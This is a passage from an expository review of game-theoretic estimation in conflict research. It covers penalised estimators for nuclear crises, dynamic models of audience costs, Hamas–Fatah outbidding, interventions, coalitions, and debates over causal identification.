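Nuclear weapons still make war more likely in the first row and less likely in the other two, but the predictions are no longer nearly certain. The historical examples also become less certain. Halving Japan's local strength in Manchukuo adds 6.3 to the Soviet payoff from war in the 2006 estimates but only 0.7 in the penalised ones. The claim that the United States would have surrendered Berlin without nuclear weapons relies on two of the most inflated coefficients.

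### Changes of sign

The two penalised estimators give the same sign for 18 of the 21 coefficients. They give conflicting estimates of the effects of a democratic attacker and a democratic defender, so these data aren't enough to determine whether democracies behave differently in such crises.

Adding the penalty to SBI also reversed some signs, which is more puzzling. The coefficient on nuclear weapons in the defender's payoff, for example, went from −3.52 to 0.13. Separation pushes an estimate away from zero, so a penalty should only pull it back. Beiser-McGrath had found in *Separation and rare events* that the Jeffreys penalty can reverse the direction of an effect in large data sets where both the outcome and the explanatory variable are rare. The crisis data set, however, is small, and its outcomes are fairly balanced. Crisman-Cox and colleagues also saw reversals with the other penalties.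 In exploratory simulations, they found reversals in small samples with highly correlated variables, but they could not establish that this was the cause here.

In simulations of ordinary logit, Rainey found that Wald tests on estimates penalised with the Jeffreys penalty often rejected a true hypothesis of no effect far more than 5% of the time, while tests with the Cauchy penalty missed real effects too often. He did not test the log-F penalty. A likelihood ratio test for each coefficient would be useful in the crisis study, although the usual p-values may be unreliable with so few cases per coefficient.

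A simulation in the supplementary materials shows how little can be learned from 58 crises. Crisman-Cox and colleagues kept the real explanatory variables and generated new outcomes from the penalised estimates, with the effect of alliances on the defender set to zero. Ordinary FIML wrongly found an alliance effect in 8% of samples, compared with 3% for the log-F version. Each detected the effect of nuclear weapons, which was not zero in the simulation, in only a quarter of samples. When a test has so little power, estimates that reach significance usually exaggerate the effect. Crisman-Cox and colleagues suggest that analysts consider a less demanding model if their results change with the choice of penalty. A simpler model seems the better choice for these crises, because the defender's nine coefficients are estimated from only 24 responses.

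## 2018 to 2026: estimating repeated conflicts

Two of the 58 crises that Signorino and Tarar study were between Japan and the Soviet Union in Manchukuo, in 1937 and 1938. Their model treats these as separate plays of the game, as nearly all the models so far would, even though a government that backs down in one crisis usually knows it will face the same opponent again.

A government may act differently today if it expects to face the same opponent again. Suppose backing down lowers its payoff by 5 now but brings peace, and each later month of peace is worth 1 more than a month of crisis. Its discount factor is 0.9, meaning that it values a payoff next month at 0.9 of the same payoff now. If the peace lasts forever, it is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + ... = 9, so the government should back down. If each peaceful month has a 50% chance of being the last, the peace is worth only 1.6, so the government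 should stand firm. How long the peace lasts depends on what both governments do, which depends in turn on how long each expects it to last.

### The fixed-point equation

Call the two countries i and j. Each month begins in a state s, such as peace or crisis, which both can see. They choose actions a_i and a_j at the same time, and the actions determine next month's state, s′. Country i's expected payoff from an action is

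v_i(a_i, s) = Σ over a_j of P_j(a_j | s) · [u_i(a_i, a_j, s) + δ · V_i(s′)].

For each action that j might take, i adds this month's payoff, u_i, to δV_i(s′), where δ is the discount factor and V_i(s′) is the value to i of starting a month in the resulting state, s′. It then averages these sums, weighting each by P_j, the probability that j takes that action.

With type 1 extreme value disturbances, which only the country itself sees, the choice probabilities are logistic and the value of a state has a simple formula:

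P_i(a_i | s) = exp[v_i(a_i, s)] / Σ over a of exp[v_i(a, s)]

V_i(s) = ln Σ over a of exp[v_i(a, s)].

(The exact formula for V_i adds a constant, which does not affect choices.) Country j has the same equations with the labels swapped. The v's appear on both sides of the equations because they determine the probabilities and values used to calculate them. An equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning a set of v's that the equations return unchanged. If δ is zero, future payoffs drop out of the equations and each month is a separate game with a logit quantal response equilibrium.

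### Peace, crisis and war by the month

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, used this kind of game to measure audience costs. Some researchers had called these costs the "dark matter" of political science because leaders who faced large ones would never back down, so the costs would never be observed. Other studies had used democracy scores as a stand-in. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco instead estimated a separate audience cost for each of 125 countries from its behaviour.

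The game has three states (peace, crisis and war) and three matching actions. Escalation takes only one side, so next month's state is the more hostile of the two actions. A country's payoff each month has four parts:

- a payoff from the current state, which depends on the lower of the two democracy scores, relative military capabilities and trade
- a cost for its own action, which depends on its income and military personnel per head
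- its audience cost, if it lowers the level of hostility while its opponent maintains or raises it
- an extra gain or loss if both countries act with hostility

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's *Supplementary Appendix* works out an equilibrium for two identical countries. Each country's payoff is 15 higher in a month of crisis or war than in a month of peace. Taking a hostile action lowers its payoff by 16, and backing down lowers it by 15. If both act with hostility in a month that began in peace, each loses another 5. In this equilibrium, a country at peace stays peaceful 88% of the time and starts a crisis 10% of the time.

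The equation shows why a country seldom starts a crisis here. Beginning next month in crisis is worth 18.1 more than beginning it at peace, or 16.3 after discounting, which is slightly more than the 16 a country loses by making a threat. A threat would therefore be slightly worthwhile if the other country were certain to stay quiet. But there is a 12% chance that the other country will escalate, in which case staying quiet is better by 21 and the crisis begins either way. On average, staying quiet is better by about 2.2, which gives the 88% chance of staying quiet and the 10% chance of making a threat.

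The real data cover 179 pairs of countries over 180 months, from 1993 to 2007. Every pair had at least one militarized incident in the source data. The table shows how often pairs moved from one state of the game to another.

| This month | Peace next month | Crisis next month | War next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 97.0% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Crisis | 71.8% | 19.6% | 8.6% |
| War | 53.6% | 10.2% | 36.2% |

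"War" here means a month that follows an attack or something more hostile, so many of these wars are brief clashes.

### What identifies an audience cost

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimate audience costs from how often a country starts disputes when at peace and how often it backs down once in one. To separate audience costs from other motives, they assume that a hostile action lowers a country's payoff by the same amount whoever the opponent is. The United States may still prefer a war with Afghanistan to one with Russia, but only because it values the wars themselves differently. They also assume that a country's audience cost is the same against every opponent and in every month.

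They fixed the monthly discount factor at 0.9 because it is hard to estimate in such models. At that rate, a payoff a year away is worth 28% as much as the same payoff today, and one two years away is worth 8%. Modeling leaders who worry about an election in two years would require a higher discount factor.

The data contain little direct evidence of countries backing down. In the model, a country incurs an audience cost only if it backs down while its opponent keeps going. When both sides stop together, as in most of the crises in the table, neither incurs one. One-sided retreats can have occurred only in months when a crisis continued or became a war, or when a war continued. The data include fewer than 500 such months from which to estimate 125 audience costs.

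Besides the payoffs, the constrained estimator has to find 18 v's for each pair of countries (2 countries × 3 actions × 3 states), or 3,222 in all. A pair may have several equilibria, but the pair must play the same one for all 15 years.

### Which countries pay most

The method did not force audience costs to be negative, but all the estimates were, which supports the idea that leaders lose by backing down. The averages below come from a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the countries into groups by the variable that best predicts their estimates. A more negative number is a larger penalty, in the same units as the disturbances.

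| Type of country | Share of countries | Average audience cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Democracies and mixed regimes* | | |
| With an interstate rival | 46% | −14 |
| No rival, directly elected executive | 21% | −17 |
| No rival, no direct election, free press | 6% | −17 |
| No rival, no direct election, no free press | 4% | −11 |
| *Autocracies* | | |
| With legal provisions for removing the leader | 15% | −12 |
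| Without such provisions | 9% | −8 |

Democracies have larger audience costs on average, but the rank correlation between audience costs and the usual democracy score is only 0.18. Belarus and Turkmenistan have large estimates, while South Korea, Israel and India have estimates that are moderate for democracies. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters under constant threat give their leaders more freedom to avoid a costly war.

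Part of that pattern might come from differences in how much data each country has. Because of the separation problem, a country that was never in a dispute would have an infinite estimate, so a country with only one or two disputes could easily have an inflated one. Countries with rivals tend to have more disputes and hence less inflation. The estimates also differ in precision. Lebanon's is −2.43 with a standard error of 0.77, while Djibouti's is −4.52 with a standard error of 10.85, so the data contain almost no information about Djibouti.

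### Larger costs, more disputes, more peace

If the opponent's behaviour stayed the same, a country with a larger audience cost would start fewer disputes, since it would have more to lose. In the equilibrium estimates, where the opponent's behaviour also changes, it usually starts more. The table gives the share of cases in which each effect occurs when one country's audience cost increases. Each pair of countries counts as two cases, one for an increase in each country's audience cost.

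| Effect of a larger audience cost | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The country starts disputes more often | 81% |
| It backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| Its opponent starts disputes less often | 84% |
| Peace is more likely in the long run | 65% |

The first effect matches the rising side of the U-shaped curve that the same two researchers later found for sanctions threats. Deterring the opponent usually has a larger effect on peace. If both countries' costs rise, peace becomes more likely in 80% of pairs.

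The shares reflect only the direction of each effect, not its size or certainty. For North and South Korea, raising both costs by about two units makes peace 8 percentage points more likely. For Israel and Lebanon, raising Lebanon's cost by one unit makes peace 10 points less likely, because the two countries start fewer disputes but the disputes last longer.

In the appendix, bootstrapped standard errors closely matched the reported ones, except for the roughly 10% of countries that had only one opponent and one or two months of conflict. The explanatory variables, which the model holds constant over time, changed little between 1993 and 2007, and disputes did not predict the changes. In simulations with 20 countries and 150 months, the average estimates of the payoffs shown were within 0.01 of the true values. That is impressive for such a large model, but the simulated audience costs ran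 only from −2 to 0, and the other payoffs were also small. With payoffs this small, disputes must have been far more common in the simulated data than in the real data, where 95% of months were peaceful.

### Hamas and Fatah

The same method suits any two rivals who meet repeatedly. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2025), in *Tug of War*, applied it to "outbidding", the theory that armed groups use terrorism to win public support from each other. Every month from 1994 to 2018, Hamas and Fatah each choose whether to attack. The state is Fatah's popularity relative to Hamas, which the researchers estimated from Palestinian opinion surveys. Group i's payoff in a month is

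β_i · s + κ_i · a_i,

where s is relative popularity, a_i is 1 if the group attacks, β_i is the value it puts on popularity and κ_i is its cost of attacking. An attack brings no benefit that month, but it shifts the next month's popularity.

A regression of popularity on the previous month's attacks estimates how an attack affects popularity, and the constrained estimator then finds the payoffs. The monthly discount factor is 0.999, which fitted best among those tried, so a payoff ten years away counts 89% as much as the same payoff now.

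Hamas cares more about popularity and has lower attack costs, but Fatah's attacks are more effective. A Fatah attack raises Fatah's relative popularity by 0.87 to 1.4 points, compared with 0.11 to 0.28 points for a Hamas attack. A point is roughly a percentage point of net trust. The estimated chance of an attack in an average month is 42% for Hamas and 11% for Fatah.

The main result compares these chances with those in a world where each group knows that its rival will never attack. Fatah is 34% more violent than it would be without competition from Hamas, an increase of about three percentage points in its chance of attacking. Hamas, however, was about 4% less violent during the peace process of the 1990s than it would have been without competition, a difference of only two or three months with attacks. Fatah was then far more popular and better at gaining support, so Hamas had less reason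 to compete.

Making attacks costlier for Hamas reduces violence overall, while making them costlier for Fatah increases it. Doing both leaves the total about the same. A regression of attacks on costs could therefore show no effect even if the groups were competing as the theory describes.

These findings depend on Fatah's greater effectiveness. Judging by Fatah's average attack rate, that estimate rests on only about 33 months with attacks. It held up under controls for the second intifada, Palestinian deaths and other factors, and in an analysis that used extreme rainfall as a source of chance variation in attacks. The assumption that one equilibrium lasted for 25 years seems more doubtful. Fatah's last recorded attack was in 2009, but in the model Hamas continues to expect attacks as before whenever popularity is at the same level. Leaving out the later years changed the estimates little.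 The model also includes Israel's responses only as part of each group's cost of attacking.

According to Clarke's test, the outbidding model fitted better than one in which the groups retaliate against each other. It did badly on a cluster of Hamas attacks in the 1990s, when Hamas was very unpopular. Other scholars have explained some of these attacks as attempts to wreck the peace talks.

### Interventions and coalitions

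Some recent studies estimate games with more players instead of more periods. In *Do Major-Power Interventions Encourage the Onset of Civil Conflict?*, Gibilisco and Montero (2022) modelled rebels who decide whether to start a war while anticipating which major powers will intervene, and powers whose decisions affect each other. They note on the *Journal of Politics* blog that close to half of civil conflicts since the 1950s have involved a major power, and a third have involved several.

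Estimates based on data from the second half of the twentieth century show that major powers are generally more willing to intervene if they expect others to do so. The exception is the United States and France, each of which tends to leave intervention to the other. If the powers committed to intervening less, civil war would become substantially more likely worldwide, while a general commitment to intervene more would change little. If the United States alone committed to intervening more, the risk of civil war would rise.

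These forecasts depend on what the powers would have done in countries that had no civil war. The analyst can't observe those decisions and has to infer them from interventions elsewhere and from the absence of rebellion. For example, Warsaw Pact members had no civil wars during the Cold War, and the expectation of Soviet intervention can account for some of that peace in the model. If potential rebels held back for a reason missing from the data, the estimate of that expectation will be wrong.

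In *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025), Kenkel and Ramsay argue that a coalition's power is not the sum of its members' power, because each ally would like the others to do the fighting. Suppose, for example, that a side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, and that each country's payoff is its side's chance of winning minus its own effort. When one country fights one enemy, each exerts an effort of 0.25 and wins half the time. If a second, identical country joins one side, the two allies together still exert only 0.25, and their chance of winning is still one half.

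Their own model combines crisis bargaining and war-fighting, and they estimate it from the escalation and outcomes of international disputes. They find that demographic and economic characteristics affect military effectiveness more than regime type or geopolitics does. They also use the model to examine the claim that earlier American entry would have made a substantial difference in both world wars. Their answer depends heavily on the model's assumptions about how allies choose their effort, because dispute records list the winner but not how hard each country tried.

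### What the estimates identify

Studies like these require many assumptions, and many political scientists would rather make fewer. Huber (2013), in *Is theory getting lost in the "identification revolution"?*, described a powerful movement in social science towards research designs that isolate cause and effect, with experiments as the ideal. Pepinsky (2013), in *Theory and Causal Identification*, recalled learning that experiments are the "gold standard" for causal inference, but also that researchers need theory to interpret correlations.

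Canen and Ramsay (2023), in *Quantifying Theory in Politics*, argue that no analysis is free of theory, because identification is always relative to a model. Researchers have regressed vote shares on district characteristics and, depending on their assumptions, interpreted the same coefficient as the slope of a best-fitting line, the average effect of a policy, the preferences of voters, or a forecast for an untried policy.

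Experiments need assumptions too, including that treating one case does not affect the others. Suppose that a fifth of states would normally suffer an attack, and that half of all states, chosen at random, receive a security guarantee. Attackers then turn to easier targets, so the rate falls to 10% among states with a guarantee and rises to 30% among the rest. The two groups differ by 20 points, but the total number of attacks has not changed. To establish what would happen if every state had a guarantee, the analyst also needs a theory of how attackers choose targets.

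The argument is right, but some assumptions are still safer than others. A randomised comparison is valid whatever the participants' motives, while an estimate of an audience cost depends on assumptions about the form of the game, the distribution of the noise and the discount factor, and on the players staying in a single equilibrium. When an experiment or something close to one is possible and the question is whether a policy had an effect, the design with fewer assumptions is better. But governments do not randomise wars, and many questions about conflict concern policies that have never existed.

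A counterfactual from a structural model describes what would happen if the estimated payoffs stayed the same and only the named feature changed. It is most believable for small changes near the observed data, such as a 1% rise in the effectiveness of Fatah's attacks, because larger changes may alter what the model holds constant. Joseph Ruggiero, then a doctoral candidate at Princeton, used disputes from 1816 to 2014 to estimate a game in which states decide whether to join wars. He concluded that China is becoming less willing to fight over Taiwan because American opposition is now more likely and Russian support less likely. That forecast assumes that the reasons for joining wars over those two centuries also apply to a war between nuclear powers.

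Researchers can sometimes check part of a structural model with a simpler design, as the rainfall analysis did for the effect of attacks on the popularity of Hamas and Fatah. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco acknowledge that they could not test the groups' attack costs, or how much the groups value popularity, as thoroughly, because estimating either requires a model of the whole game.
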